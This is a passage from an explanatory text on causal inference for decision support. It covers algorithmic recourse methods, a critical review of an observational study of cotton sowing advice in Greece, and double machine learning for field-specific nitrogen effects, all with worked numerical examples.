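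*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods in a common framework. One test used a neural network with seven inputs, trained on records of criminal defendants. The method of Wachter and colleagues flipped the output in 74 per cent of cases and altered one input each time. DiCE succeeded in every case and altered 1.2 inputs on average. ROAR, which is designed to give advice that stays valid after the model is retrained, succeeded in 88 per cent of cases but altered all seven inputs.

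It is hard to generate recommendations that still work when the model changes, even with methods designed for this. Ahmed and colleagues tested seven such methods by generating recommendations for loan applicants with one neural network and checking them on another trained on a different version of the credit data. One method's success rate stayed at 100 per cent, while another's fell from 92 to 42 per cent. All these figures measure whether a model's output changed, not whether a defendant would have stayed out of trouble or a borrower would have repaid.

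### What the software holds constant

Anyone with access to a model can check a what-if explanation by running the model on the changed inputs, which makes these explanations useful for challenging a decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hypothetical person who is refused entry to an event because a model links their country of origin to Covid. Learning that a different country of origin would have lowered the predicted risk gives this person grounds to complain, even though they can't change where they come from.

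Wachter and colleagues also hoped that what-ifs would help people get a better result next time. Their definition has a serious gap for that purpose, because it assumes that all other variables stay constant and, as they acknowledge, doesn't rely on knowledge of the world's causal structure. The other inputs do stay constant in the software, but they may not in a field, and the input that changes may be only a symptom rather than a cause.

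Greenness is a symptom of this kind. In the previous section's model, a greenness index 0.1 higher would raise the forecast by 0.8 tonnes, but the farmer would still have to find out what makes the leaves greener and whether that also raises the yield.

Karimi and colleagues illustrate the problem of downstream changes with the example of a team choosing a site for a rice paddy. A what-if explanation might suggest higher ground. But if temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, moving uphill also changes the temperature input, and the forecast may not improve.

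A what-if explanation can also understate how much a person needs to change. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender who approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 would need a raise of 0.5 if their spending stayed the same. But people who earn more tend to spend more. If spending rises by α for each extra unit of income, the applicant needs a raise of 0.5/(1 − α), which is 1 unit when α is 0.5. If α is 1 or more, no raise is large enough.

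### Infer, act, compute

Algorithmic recourse means finding actions that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Karimi and colleagues propose to search over actions instead of over altered inputs:

minimize cost(a) subject to f(x(a)) reaching the target

Here x(a) is the full set of inputs after action a, including any changes a caused. Computing it requires a structural causal model and the three steps that the first section applied to a poor wheat field. U again stands for everything unrecorded about the case.

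In an invented example, advisory software rates plots for a vegetable crop by the score X₁ + X₂, where X₁ is the amount of compost and X₂ is soil moisture, both in arbitrary units. It recommends planting at a score of 10. Compost helps soil hold water, and the equation for moisture is

X₂ = 0.5 × X₁ + U

One plot has X₁ = 4 and X₂ = 3, so its score is 7. The farmer wants to know how much compost would raise the score to 10.

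1. Infer the background factors. U must be 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the plot is moister than its compost alone would make it.
2. Impose the action. Set X₁ to a new value, and keep both the equation for moisture and the plot's own U.
3. Compute the consequences. With X₁ = 6, moisture rises to 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4, and the score is 10.

If a what-if explanation is calculated as though the inputs were independent, moisture stays at 3 and the suggested change is to raise X₁ to 7. But raising X₁ to 7 would also raise moisture to 4.5, giving a score of 11.5. The farmer would have added 3 units of compost when 2 were enough.

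Treating inputs as independent is also a causal assumption, and sometimes it is correct. Perhaps compost does not affect moisture, and the two are correlated only because farmers put more compost on clay, which holds water with or without it. Raising X₁ to 6 would then leave moisture at 3 and the score at 9, and the correct answer would be 7 after all.

The calculation also has to fit the kind of action. Irrigation adds water to whatever the soil already holds, so compost still matters. A climate-controlled greenhouse, which Karimi and colleagues suggest for the rice growers, overrides the effect of altitude on temperature.

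They tested their method on 50 people whom a model trained on German credit data had classed as risky. Actions taken straight from what-ifs required on average 39 per cent more total change than causal ones when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. Total change is the sum of the changes to the inputs, each relative to that input's range. For one 32-year-old man, the what-if was to wait six years. The causal method recommended that he apply a year later for $800 less. The calculation assumed that the smaller loan would also have a shorter term, which lowered his predicted risk further.

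Karimi and colleagues prove that, under a known causal model, the causal action requiring the least effort never requires more effort than a what-if action that works. The experiment could therefore only measure how much effort is saved, and it did so using linear equations that the researchers had fitted to a graph they chose.

### Changing the forecast and improving the outcome

Even with a perfect causal model, this method aims at the wrong target for a farmer, because it seeks a favourable output from the software. König and colleagues distinguish acceptance, which is a favourable output, from improvement, which is a favourable change in the outcome that the model predicts. With Ŷ for the output, Y for the outcome and t for the required probability, the two kinds of recourse differ in one symbol:

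- causal recourse: minimize cost(a) subject to P(Ŷ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t
- improvement-focused recourse: minimize cost(a) subject to P(Y = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t

Their example is a hospital that screens visitors for Covid with a model that uses symptoms. Cough drops suppress a cough and so lower the predicted risk. Causal recourse may therefore recommend them and correctly describe their effect on the prediction, but the visitor is as likely to be infected as before. Vaccination lowers the actual risk. Similarly, if a model diagnoses a root disease from yellow leaves, a dose of nitrogen may turn the leaves green and make the diagnosis more favorable while the roots keep rotting.

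König and colleagues measured the difference on simulated data with three inputs, two of them causes of the outcome and one an effect of it. The table shows their results, with t at 95 per cent for the two causal methods.

| Method | Output became favourable | Outcome improved | Output favourable after refitting the model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 98% | 17% | 67% | 2.28 |
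| Causal recourse | 100% | 23% | 73% | 2.18 |
| Improvement-focused recourse | 98% | 96% | 98% | 3.32 |

Causal knowledge about the inputs alone helped very little here. Choosing actions to improve the outcome itself helped much more, but those actions took about 50% more effort. In a second test, on partly simulated data about hiring programmers, the first two methods recommended only changes to applicants' profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The model then accepted the applicants, although their skill had not improved.

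Symptoms explain only part of the gap. Even when all three inputs were causes of the outcome, the first two methods improved it in fewer than half of the cases. They search for the least demanding action that lifts the predicted probability past the model's 50 per cent threshold, and someone just past that threshold has only about an even chance of a good outcome. Likewise, a farmer who does just enough to move a field from "likely to fail" to "likely to succeed" has only about an even chance of success.

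All of these tests supplied the methods with correct causal knowledge, so the 96 per cent is a best case. The argument for aiming at improvement is still stronger in farming than in banking, where most of this research takes its examples. A loan applicant who games the model still gets the loan, but a farmer gains nothing from a better forecast unless the harvest also improves.

Gaming a model also tends to stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when many people follow the same advice and the owner then retrains the model. Applicants who earn a master's degree learn something, so the retrained model will probably still reward the degree. If they use a tool to generate daily GitHub activity, the activity no longer reflects skill, and the retrained model may ignore it and reject them again. The researchers recommend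 acting only on causes of the outcome. Avasarala, Gupta and Jabbari (2026) study the lender's side in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*. In experiments on credit data, models that accounted for the causal effects of people's responses gave applicants less incentive to manipulate inputs that don't affect repayment.

### When the equations are uncertain

An analyst has to estimate the equation for soil moisture from data, and the estimate may be wrong. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that when an action has downstream effects, no amount or type of data can in general guarantee that it will succeed unless the true equations are known. Two sets of equations can give the same predictions for every observation and experiment but different answers about a particular case, as with the poor wheat fields in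 the first section.

Karimi and colleagues offer two ways to handle this. The first is to average over many equations that fit the data. Suppose the slope in the compost example is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Raising X₁ to 6 gives a score of 9.4 with the lower slope and 10.6 with the higher one. The average is 10, but the action has a 50% chance of failing. They therefore require the average score to exceed the threshold by some multiple of the score's standard deviation. With a multiple of one, X₁ must be raised to 6.5, which gives a score of 10 even with the lower slope.

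The second way holds the inputs that the action can't affect at their recorded values and averages over similar cases, much as a field-specific effect does, instead of inferring U for the individual case. If U averages zero among similar plots, the recommendation is X₁ = 6.67, because the calculation no longer uses the fact that this plot is unusually moist. However, the analyst doesn't have to assume any particular form for the equations. Both approaches need the right graph and no hidden confounders.

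In a simulated loan problem with seven variables, only 19 per cent of the actions worked when the researchers chose them using fitted straight-line equations. Averaging over many possible equations raised this to 100 per cent, and averaging over similar applicants raised it to 93 or 94. The safer actions also took more effort, which averaged 18 for the first method and 22 to 24 for the second, against 15 for the straight-line equations. The 19 per cent figure applies to a simple linear classifier and is the least typical in the paper. The same faulty equations gave working actions in 80 per cent of cases with a neural network and 94 per cent with a random forest, so the harm from a wrong equation depends heavily on the model making the decision.

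U may also change over time. Plečko and colleagues describe a student who fails an exam without having gone to office hours, then goes to them and retakes the exam two weeks later. The student's ability carries over to the second attempt, but sleep and stress may not. Farming has this problem every year, because U includes the weather. If the inferred U of 1 came from a wet season and U is 0 the next season, the plot with X₁ = 6 scores 9 and misses the target. Plečko and colleagues develop methods for estimating how much of U persists, using records of the same individual before and after an action. Many farms have repeated records of the same fields, but seldom with only one thing changed.

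The causal graph may also be uncertain. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose data fit two graphs, one in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder action that changes both savings and debt works under both. The paper's strict method recommends an action only if it succeeds under every graph that fits the data. A relaxed version accepts actions that succeed under a specified share of those graphs.

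With three variables and six candidate graphs, the strict method found an action for 91 per cent of simulated people, and 99 per cent of those actions worked. It did much worse with 20 variables in a chain and 20 candidate graphs. Of 1,000 people, 341 received a recommendation, and it worked for 251 of them. The relaxed method, which required success under 80 per cent of the graphs, gave recommendations to 436 people, but they worked for only 184. This method could recommend an action that failed under four of the graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four.

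All 436 of those recommendations had passed a fresh check against the fitted causal models. That check can't detect when the true graph is one of those under which the action fails, and nobody could have counted the 184 outside a simulation. Success in these tests also means only that the classifier gave a favourable output, so the share of people whose real situation improved could be even lower.

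Li and colleagues suggest that a recommendation should come with a list of the candidate graphs under which it fails. For the vegetable plot, the advice might read: "Add 2 units of compost. This will be enough if compost makes your soil hold more water, but not if your soil is moist only because of its clay." A farmer who has dug that plot for twenty years may well know which is true.

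## Estimating the effect of following a recommendation

In the recourse experiments, success mostly meant that a model changed its output, but farmers need to know whether following the advice improves the harvest. In *Evaluating Digital Agriculture Recommendations with Causal Inference*, Tsoumas, Giannarakis and colleagues (2023) studied this question for a service they had designed to advise Greek cotton growers on when to sow. A farmers' cooperative in Orchomenos, in central Greece, used the service in the spring of 2021. The researchers drew a causal graph of the farms, estimated the effect from the cooperative's records rather than from an experiment, and concluded that sowing on a recommended day raised yields by 12 to 17 per cent.

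### The sowing rules

Cotton seed needs warm soil to germinate. Agronomists put the minimum at a daily average of 16°C, and below 10°C the seedlings come up weak and malformed. A farmer who sows just before a cold spell may have to replant the field. The service checks the forecast for each field against five rules from the agronomic literature.

| Temperature | Required | Days after sowing | Priority |
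|---|---|---|---|
| Soil, daily mean | above 18°C | 10 | optimum |
| Air, daily maximum | above 26°C | 5 | optimum |
| Soil, daily mean | above 15.56°C | 5 | mandatory |
| Soil, daily minimum | above 10°C | 5 | mandatory |
| Air, daily minimum | above 10°C | 5 | mandatory |

Each day gets a score from 0 (bad) to 3 (good), and it scores 3 only if the forecast meets all five rules. The scoring does not use machine learning from past yields.

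The rules require forecasts ten days ahead, in enough detail to tell one field from another. The researchers' own weather model had a 2 km grid but covered only the next two and a half days. A public global forecast covered 15 days, but on a grid of roughly 25 km. The researchers combined the two by applying the global forecast's trend to the local one. For example, if the global forecast gives 20°C for tomorrow and 22°C for the sixth day, and the local one gives 19°C for tomorrow, the combined forecast for the sixth day is 19 × 22/20 = 20.9°C.

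The five-day forecasts differed from a nearby weather station's measurements by an average of 2.4°C for the daily maximum and 2.75°C for the minimum. Errors of this size can easily put a day on the wrong side of a threshold. The station did not measure soil temperature, so the researchers could not check the forecasts used in three of the five rules.

In a similar check against two weather stations, an older planting tool from the University of California forecast the correct planting conditions 75 per cent of the time. Such checks show how well a service predicts the weather, whereas the Greek study was meant to measure the effect on yield. Its researchers knew of no earlier work that had used causal reasoning to evaluate farm advice.

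### Who counts as treated

The cooperative published the scores as daily maps on its website, which the farmers visited every day during the season. The cooperative later supplied the boundaries, seed variety, sowing date, harvest date and yield of 171 fields. The researchers counted a field as treated (T = 1) if its sowing day scored 3, and as a control (T = 0) if the day scored 0, 1 or 2. This gave 51 treated fields and 120 controls.

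The effect they wanted was

average treatment effect = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

where Y is the yield. It compares the average yield if every farmer sowed on a favourable day with the average if every farmer sowed on an unfavourable one. Tsoumas and colleagues call this the effect of following the recommendation, but the records don't show whether anyone followed it. A farmer who never opened the map and happened to sow on a day that scored 3 counts as treated. A farmer who studied the map every morning but sowed on a day that scored 2, because the machine was free, counts as a control, along with someone who sowed on a day that scored 0. This is a coarse version of the yes-or-no coding that Sitokonstantinou, a co-author, has since criticized.

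The effect of sowing on a favourable day can be much larger than the effect of the service. If, for example, a favourable day adds 450 kg of cotton per hectare and the maps move one field in ten from an unfavourable day to a favourable one, the service adds an average of 45 kg per hectare. If experienced growers would have picked the same days without the service, it adds nothing. Giannarakis (2023), one of the two lead researchers, writes in a blog post that the team wanted to know the "incremental impact of our product" on yields. Measuring this would require some idea of when the farmers would have sown without the maps, and the study has no such comparison.

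### The back-door criterion

Farmers don't choose their sowing days at random, so the treated fields may differ from the others in ways that also affect yield. The researchers drew a graph of 15 variables to represent these differences. In the graph, seed variety, soil moisture, topsoil composition and field shape influence both the sowing day and the yield. Field shape matters a little, since plants at the edge grow differently. The weather on the sowing day influences the forecast, the treatment and the growth of the crop.

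A back-door path is a route between the treatment and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. One such path runs from the sowing day back to seed variety, a confounder, and from there to yield. A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion if

- no variable in Z is a direct or indirect effect of the treatment, and
- Z blocks every back-door path.

Holding a variable on a path constant blocks that path. The exception is a variable where two arrows meet, which blocks the path until someone holds it constant, as in the breakfast example. If Z meets both conditions, then

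P(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | t, z) × P(z)

The wheat example used the same formula, with soil type as Z. An analyst can estimate every quantity on the right-hand side from records, and can therefore use the formula to estimate the effect of an action from observational data.

For the cotton fields, the adjustment set consisted of the minimum and maximum temperature on the sowing day, soil moisture, organic carbon, the proportions of silt, clay and sand, field shape, seed variety, and farm practices before and during sowing. Crop growth and harvest date were left out because the sowing day affects them. Adjusting for them would hide part of the effect, just as comparing only upright wheat hid the harm from nitrogen.

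The adjustment set also excludes the forecast. The score is calculated from the forecast, so fields with identical forecasts always have the same score, and adjusting for the forecast would leave no differences in score to compare. In the graph, holding the sowing-day weather constant blocks the path through the forecast instead. This choice is open to question, because a farmer who waits for a favourable day also gets that day's warmth, which is arguably part of what the advice offers. The adjusted estimate compares fields with different scores sown on similarly warm days, which is a narrower comparison than the choice a farmer faces in April.

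### Practices that nobody measured

The weakest part of the graph is its treatment of farmers' skill. Skilled growers may be better at choosing a sowing day and also better at irrigating, fertilizing and controlling pests. The researchers had no data on skill or on any of these practices. They assumed that the practices were the same on every field, because the cooperative had common routines, applied fertilizer uniformly and owned its machinery jointly, and because its directors saw no significant differences between fields. They also assumed that skill affects the crop only through these practices. If both assumptions hold, skill can't be a confounder, so they left it out of the graph.

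The assumption may be roughly right for a small cooperative, but it is based on the directors' impressions. Yields varied more than fivefold, from 1,250 to 6,960 kg per hectare. Soil, seed and sowing date could explain much of this variation, but so could the quality of the farming.

Even a moderate difference in farming quality between the treated and control fields would bias the estimate. Suppose careful farmers get an extra 1,000 kg per hectare whatever day they sow, and they own 60 per cent of the treated fields but only 30 per cent of the controls. The treated fields would yield 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 kg per hectare more on average, even if the sowing day had no effect.

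The farmers also owned their machinery jointly. If they shared a seed drill, somebody had to decide which fields to sow first, and the graph doesn't include that decision. If the cooperative sowed its best land in the warmest week, the estimate would attribute some of the land's effect to the sowing day. Adjusting for the soil variables would probably remove only some of this bias, because they are rough measurements from a European soil map and a satellite index of soil moisture.

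### Propensity scores

If soil type is the only confounder and there are two types, an analyst can compare fields with the same soil in a small table. The cotton data had 21 columns of adjustment variables, 13 of them for seed varieties, and only 171 fields, so hardly any two fields would match on every variable.

A propensity score reduces all these columns to one number, e(z) = P(T = 1 | Z = z), the probability that a field with characteristics z receives the treatment. In the wheat example, the score for the high nitrogen rate is 0.2 on fertile soil and 0.8 on poor soil. For the cotton fields, the researchers estimated the score with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no result.

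The regression classified 81 per cent of fields correctly, compared with 70 per cent for labelling every field a control. It gave a randomly chosen treated field a higher score than a randomly chosen control about 88 per cent of the time. This performance means that the two groups were quite different, so there were few comparable pairs. That is a drawback here, although the same performance would be welcome in most uses of machine learning.

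The researchers therefore removed every field with a score below 0.2 or above 0.8. This excluded 3 of the 51 treated fields and 83 of the 120 controls, leaving 48 and 37. Most fields sown on unfavourable days therefore had no good counterpart among those sown on favourable days. Tsoumas and colleagues describe the overlap among the remaining 85 fields as decent. An estimate based on them applies to fields that could plausibly have been sown on either kind of day. It is probably of little use for judging the effect of sowing in a cold first week of April, when a warning might be most valuable.

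### Five ways to estimate the effect

The back-door formula specifies which comparison to make but not how to make it with limited data. The researchers used five methods.

**Linear regression** fits yield = a + τT + b₁Z₁ + b₂Z₂ + … and takes τ as the estimated effect. It assumes that each variable adds a linear term to the yield and that a favourable day adds the same amount everywhere.

**Matching** pairs each field with the most similar field in the other group and averages the differences in yield. It doesn't assume that yield varies linearly with the other variables, but with so many variables, even the closest match may not be very similar.

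**Inverse propensity weighting** gives extra weight to fields whose treatment was unusual for their type:

effect = average of [ T × Y / e(Z) − (1 − T) × Y / (1 − e(Z)) ]

In the wheat example, each of the 20 fertile fields with high nitrogen counts as 1/0.2 = 5 fields, and each of the 80 poor ones as 1/0.8 = 1.25. Each soil type then counts as 100 fields, and the average yield at the high rate is 7.5 t/ha. The same weighting gives 6.75 t/ha at the low rate, so the effect is again 0.75 t/ha. Scores near 0 or 1 produce very large weights, which is one reason for trimming. With the limits at 0.2 and 0.8, no field counts as more than five.

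**The T-learner** trains two models to predict yield, one on the treated fields and the other on the controls. It applies both models to every field and averages the differences between their predictions. Researchers call such procedures meta-learners because they can use any prediction method. This study used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

**The X-learner** starts with the same two models. For each treated field, it subtracts the control model's prediction from the actual yield. For each control field, it subtracts the actual yield from the treated model's prediction. It then trains a model on each set of differences and combines the two models' estimates, using the propensity score to set the weights. This helps when one group is much larger than the other. Both meta-learners can also estimate how the effect varies between fields, but the study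 used only the average effects.

| Method | Effect (kg/ha) | 95% interval | Share of mean yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 546 | 211 to 880 | 17% |
| Matching | 448 | 186 to 760 | 14% |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 471 | 138 to 816 | 15% |
| T-learner | 372 | 215 to 528 | 12% |
| X-learner | 437 | 300 to 574 | 14% |

The mean yield was 3,145 kg/ha. The headline figure of 12 to 17 per cent covers only the five central estimates, so it understates the uncertainty. The interval for weighting alone runs from about 4 to 26 per cent of the mean yield.

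Even these intervals may be too narrow. Sowing lasted about a month, and fields sown on the same day had the same recorded weather and largely the same forecast. A downpour in one week could have damaged many fields at once. The 171 fields therefore provide less evidence than 171 independent trials would, and an interval that treats them as independent overstates the precision.

The agreement between methods suggests that the result doesn't depend on straight-line equations or on a particular way of matching. But all five methods adjust for the same variables, so if farming skill is a confounder they omit, it can push all five estimates in the same direction. Tsoumas and colleagues suggest counting a tool as beneficial if the methods agree that its effect is significant. That rule is too generous, since methods that omit the same confounder can easily agree.

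### What the refutation tests can detect

Nobody knows the true effect, so the researchers couldn't check their estimates against it. They ran four refutation tests instead, using a software library described in *DoWhy* (2020). The library divides causal analysis into drawing a graph, finding an adjustment set, estimating the effect, and trying to refute the estimate.

1. The placebo test shuffles the treatment labels among the fields. The estimated effect should disappear, and it fell to between −26 and 51 kg/ha, none of which differed significantly from zero.
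2. The random common cause test adds a column of random numbers to the adjustment set. The estimate should hardly change, and no method's estimate moved by more than 16 kg/ha.
3. The subset test removes some fields at random. Again the estimate should hold, and the largest change was 28 kg/ha.
4. The unobserved common cause test simulates a hidden confounder that affects both treatment and yield. The estimates fell from 546 to 85 kg/ha for linear regression, from 448 to 116 for matching and from 471 to 113 for weighting. The researchers report no such figures for the two meta-learners.

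The first three tests can catch faulty code and unstable estimates, but they can't detect a missing confounder. In the wheat example, suppose an analyst forgets about soil and concludes that high nitrogen lowers yields by 1.2 t/ha. Shuffling the nitrogen labels brings the estimated effect close to zero, because both groups then contain the same mix of soils. Adding random numbers or removing a few fields at random leaves the estimate near −1.2, so it passes all three tests even though its sign is wrong.

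The library's guide, PyWhy's *Refuting Effect Estimates*, describes tests of this kind as necessary conditions for a good estimation procedure, so a procedure that fails one has a problem, but one that passes may still be flawed. Mendez makes the same point in *A Beginner's Guide to Causal Inference with DoWhy*, using simulated data whose true effect is 1.0. Several estimators come close to 1.0 and the tests come out as they should, but Mendez warns that the analyst must still assume that every confounder has been measured.

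Users of the library don't always respect this limit. *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (2026) reports placebo effects close to zero and concludes that "the estimation is valid". *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) more carefully states that passing the tests proves neither causality nor the correctness of the graph. In the cotton study, Tsoumas and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a confounder or an interaction, but they also call the service "a provably valuable tool", which the tests can't support.

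The fourth test addresses the main concern most directly, and its results are the least reassuring. The simulated confounder removed between 74 and 84 per cent of the estimated effect, leaving an effect of about 3 or 4 per cent of the mean yield. An earlier workshop paper, *Evaluating Digital Tools for Sustainable Agriculture using Causal Inference* (Tsoumas, Giannarakis and colleagues, 2022), explains that each figure is an average over a grid of confounders of different strengths. With weak or moderate confounders, the estimates mostly stayed positive and close to the originals, but with strong ones they became volatile. The average therefore depends on which strengths the analyst puts in the grid, and 85 kg/ha isn't a lower limit on the true effect. The grid also can't show how strong the confounding was in Orchomenos.

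A more informative placebo would share the real treatment's confounders but be unable to affect the outcome. Shuffled labels don't qualify, because shuffling also breaks their connection to the confounders. *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes* (2023) discusses variables that do, as well as placebo outcomes, which share influences with the real outcome but which the treatment can't affect.

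The previous year's yield, which the cooperative supplied for some of the fields, is a good candidate for a placebo outcome, because a sowing day in 2021 can't have changed the harvest of 2020. If the treated fields had already yielded more in 2020, after adjustment for soil and seed, this would point to better land or better farming. None of the four refutation tests uses these yields. Such a difference would have been an important finding, but its absence would have been only limited reassurance because, as *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (2022) points out, a small sample can easily fail to reveal a real bias. The code and dataset are public, so other researchers can examine the analysis.

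### The reason for the advice

If a grower in Orchomenos asks why the map is red today, a good answer is that the soil will probably fall below 10°C this week and the seedlings will come up weak. This answer explains the outcome, and it comes from decades of agronomic research on germination, not from the causal graph of the 15 variables. The graph helps estimate whether sowing on the recommended days gives better results.

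The germination rules provide a mechanism, and the yield analysis estimates the benefit of following the recommendation. A farmer has good reason to want both, because neither implies the other. Cold soil would still harm cotton seedlings if the study had found no effect on yield. The forecasts might be too inaccurate to identify the cold days, for example, or the plants might recover by September. Nor would a reliable gain of 450 kg/ha show that temperature was responsible, since days that score 3 might also tend to be dry, and dry soil might be easier to sow.

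The service is also unusual because explaining the model nearly explains the outcome. The software gives a low score because the forecast temperature is below a threshold, which is set because cold harms the crop. It would be harder to get such an explanation from a model trained on past yields. The explanation can still be false on a particular day if the forecast is wrong.

Tsoumas and colleagues expect their kind of evaluation to increase farmers' trust in digital tools and speed up adoption, but they did not measure trust before or after the farmers saw any results. Trust cannot be inferred from the sowing dates either. Farmers sowed about 70 per cent of the fields on days that scored below 3, but favourable days may have been rare, and the farmers had to share machinery.

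### After the first season

The researchers consider the external validity of their estimates low, meaning the figures may not apply to farms with other routines. The study covers one cooperative in one spring, while Greece has about 37,000 cotton farmers, according to *Country Report Greece 2025* (2026) by ICAC, an intergovernmental cotton organization. The benefit of a favourable day also depends on how cold the other days are, which changes from year to year.

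The service nevertheless expanded quickly, going national and adding maize and sunflower for the 2022 season. The researchers planned to use these pilots to test whether their results held for other seasons, crops and places. In early 2023, Giannarakis wrote that the expansion, in collaboration with the seed and pesticide company Corteva, was "delivering proven value to its users". Corteva's Greek branch had supported the original study. Corteva's brochure *ΒΑΜΒΑΚΙ 2024* (2024) still advertises daily sowing maps for all three crops, made with the same research centre at the National Observatory of Athens, but gives no figures for their effect on yields.

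The researchers also proposed trying the front-door criterion, another way of identifying the effect. It follows the effect through an intermediate variable, here crop growth measured by satellite. It can work even when a hidden confounder affects both the treatment and the outcome, as long as that confounder doesn't also affect the intermediate variable. Farming skill would probably fail this condition, because good farmers grow bigger plants.

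Other developers evaluate farm advice by simulation. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) tests a system that uses language models to advise maize growers during the season. Its evaluation covers 11 monsoon seasons, from 2015 to 2025, in one irrigated and one rainfed region of South Asia. A crop simulator compares the system's advice with the standard regional recommendations on yield, profit and sustainability, and the system receives only the data available on each decision date. The simulator can run both sets of advice on the same field in the same season, so hidden differences between farmers can't bias the comparison. But the result depends on how well the simulator represents real maize, and the simulation doesn't account for farmers who ignore the advice or follow only part of it.

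A randomized trial would deal with both problems. Researchers could offer the maps to a random selection of cooperatives that don't yet have them and compare their harvests with those of the rest. This would estimate the effect of offering the service, including to farmers who ignore it, and would show how often the maps change when farmers sow. Tsoumas and colleagues object that field experiments are slow and expensive and can endanger a farmer's crop. Ordering people to sow on cold days would endanger crops, but a trial doesn't have to do that. *Causal inference for sustainable and resilient agriculture*, Sitokonstantinou's slides on this work, lists a cross-check with experiments among the next steps.

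## Estimating effects for a particular field

The cotton study estimated an average gain, but a grower has to decide about one field at a time. Suppose advisory software forecasts 9 tonnes per hectare for each of two wheat fields at their present nitrogen rate. One has sandy soil, while the other is rich in humus, which releases nitrogen. Grain sells for 200 per tonne and nitrogen costs 1.2 per kilogram, so another 40 kg per hectare costs 48.

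| | Extra grain | Value of grain | Cost of nitrogen | Net gain per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy field | 0.5 t/ha | 100 | 48 | +52 |
| Humus-rich field | 0.1 t/ha | 20 | 48 | −28 |

The two forecasts are identical, so they don't show this difference. The average effect of 0.3 t/ha is worth 60, which would justify the extra nitrogen on both fields, for a mean gain of 12 per hectare. Fertilizing only the sandy field raises the mean gain to 26.

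The grower therefore needs the field-specific effect:

θ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here Y(1) is the yield a field would have with the extra nitrogen, Y(0) is its yield without it, and X is the field's measured characteristics. Because θ(x) is an average over fields with the same recorded characteristics, a heavily manured field gets the same estimate as an unmanured field that otherwise matches it if the records include soil type but not manure.

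The action has to be specific too. *Evaluating crop rotations around the world using satellite imagery* (2025) criticizes earlier meta-analyses for estimating the benefit of more diverse rotations without regard to which crop follows which.

The simplest way to estimate θ(x) is to train a model to predict yield, run it at both nitrogen rates and subtract. But the model is trained to predict the level of yield, and most of the variation in yield may come from soil and weather, so it may predict yield well and still estimate the effect of nitrogen poorly. Double machine learning and causal forests are designed to estimate that effect directly.

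### Double machine learning

The online textbook *Machine Learning for Causal Inference* credits double machine learning to a 2018 paper by Chernozhukov and colleagues. The 2025 Lithuanian study of winter wheat and soil carbon, *Causal Effects of Winter Wheat on Soil Organic Carbon Under Climate Variability*, sets it out with two equations:

Y = θ(X) × T + g(X, W) + ε

T = f(X, W) + η

X contains the characteristics that the effect may vary with, and W contains other variables to adjust for. The functions g and f can have any shape, and ε and η are noise. The estimation has four steps.

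1. Train a model to predict the outcome Y from X and W, leaving out the treatment.
2. Train a second model to predict the treatment T from X and W.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value. This leaves two residuals, Ỹ and T̃.
4. Choose the θ that minimizes the average of [Ỹ − θ(X) × T̃]².

For example, in the 200 wheat fields from the first section, average yield is 8.6 t/ha on fertile soil and 5.8 t/ha on poor soil. The share of fields with the high nitrogen rate is 0.2 on fertile soil and 0.8 on poor soil.

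| Fields | Nitrogen residual | Yield residual |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fertile, high rate | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 9.0 − 8.6 = 0.4 |
| 80 fertile, low rate | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 8.5 − 8.6 = −0.1 |
| 80 poor, high rate | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 6.0 − 5.8 = 0.2 |
| 20 poor, low rate | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 5.0 − 5.8 = −0.8 |

On fertile soil the yield residual is always half the nitrogen residual, and on poor soil the two are equal. The field-specific effects are therefore 0.5 and 1.0 t/ha, as before. Fitting a single slope to all 200 fields gives 0.75 t/ha.

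Using two models partly protects the estimate against mistakes in either. If the yield model ignores soil and predicts 7.2 t/ha everywhere, the overall slope is still 0.75, because soil no longer influences the nitrogen residuals. If only the nitrogen model ignores soil, the slope falls to 0.48, which is too low but has the right sign. If both ignore it, the result is the raw difference of −1.2. In general, the error in θ depends on products of the two models' errors, so small errors have little effect on the estimate.

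The residuals for each field should come from models trained on other fields, a technique called cross-fitting. Otherwise a flexible model could fit the yields it was trained on so closely that hardly any residual is left to analyse.

Like the methods in the cotton study, double machine learning can't adjust for unrecorded confounders, and it needs some farmers to depart from the usual practice for their land. If everyone set the nitrogen rate strictly by soil type, T̃ would be zero on every field and step 4 would have no information to use.

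W must also exclude anything that the treatment changes. The 2026 preprint on nitrogen in wheat and barley may break this rule. It uses double machine learning to test whether nitrogen works better after diverse crop rotations or in drought, and its control variables include a satellite index of greenness over the season. Nitrogen makes leaves greener, so adjusting for greenness can remove much of the yield gain the study is meant to measure. This may be one reason why its estimated average effect is so close to zero. Its estimates for individual fields fall on both sides of zero, but they come from only 110 records, with 12 in the smallest subgroup.

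### Soil carbon in Lithuania

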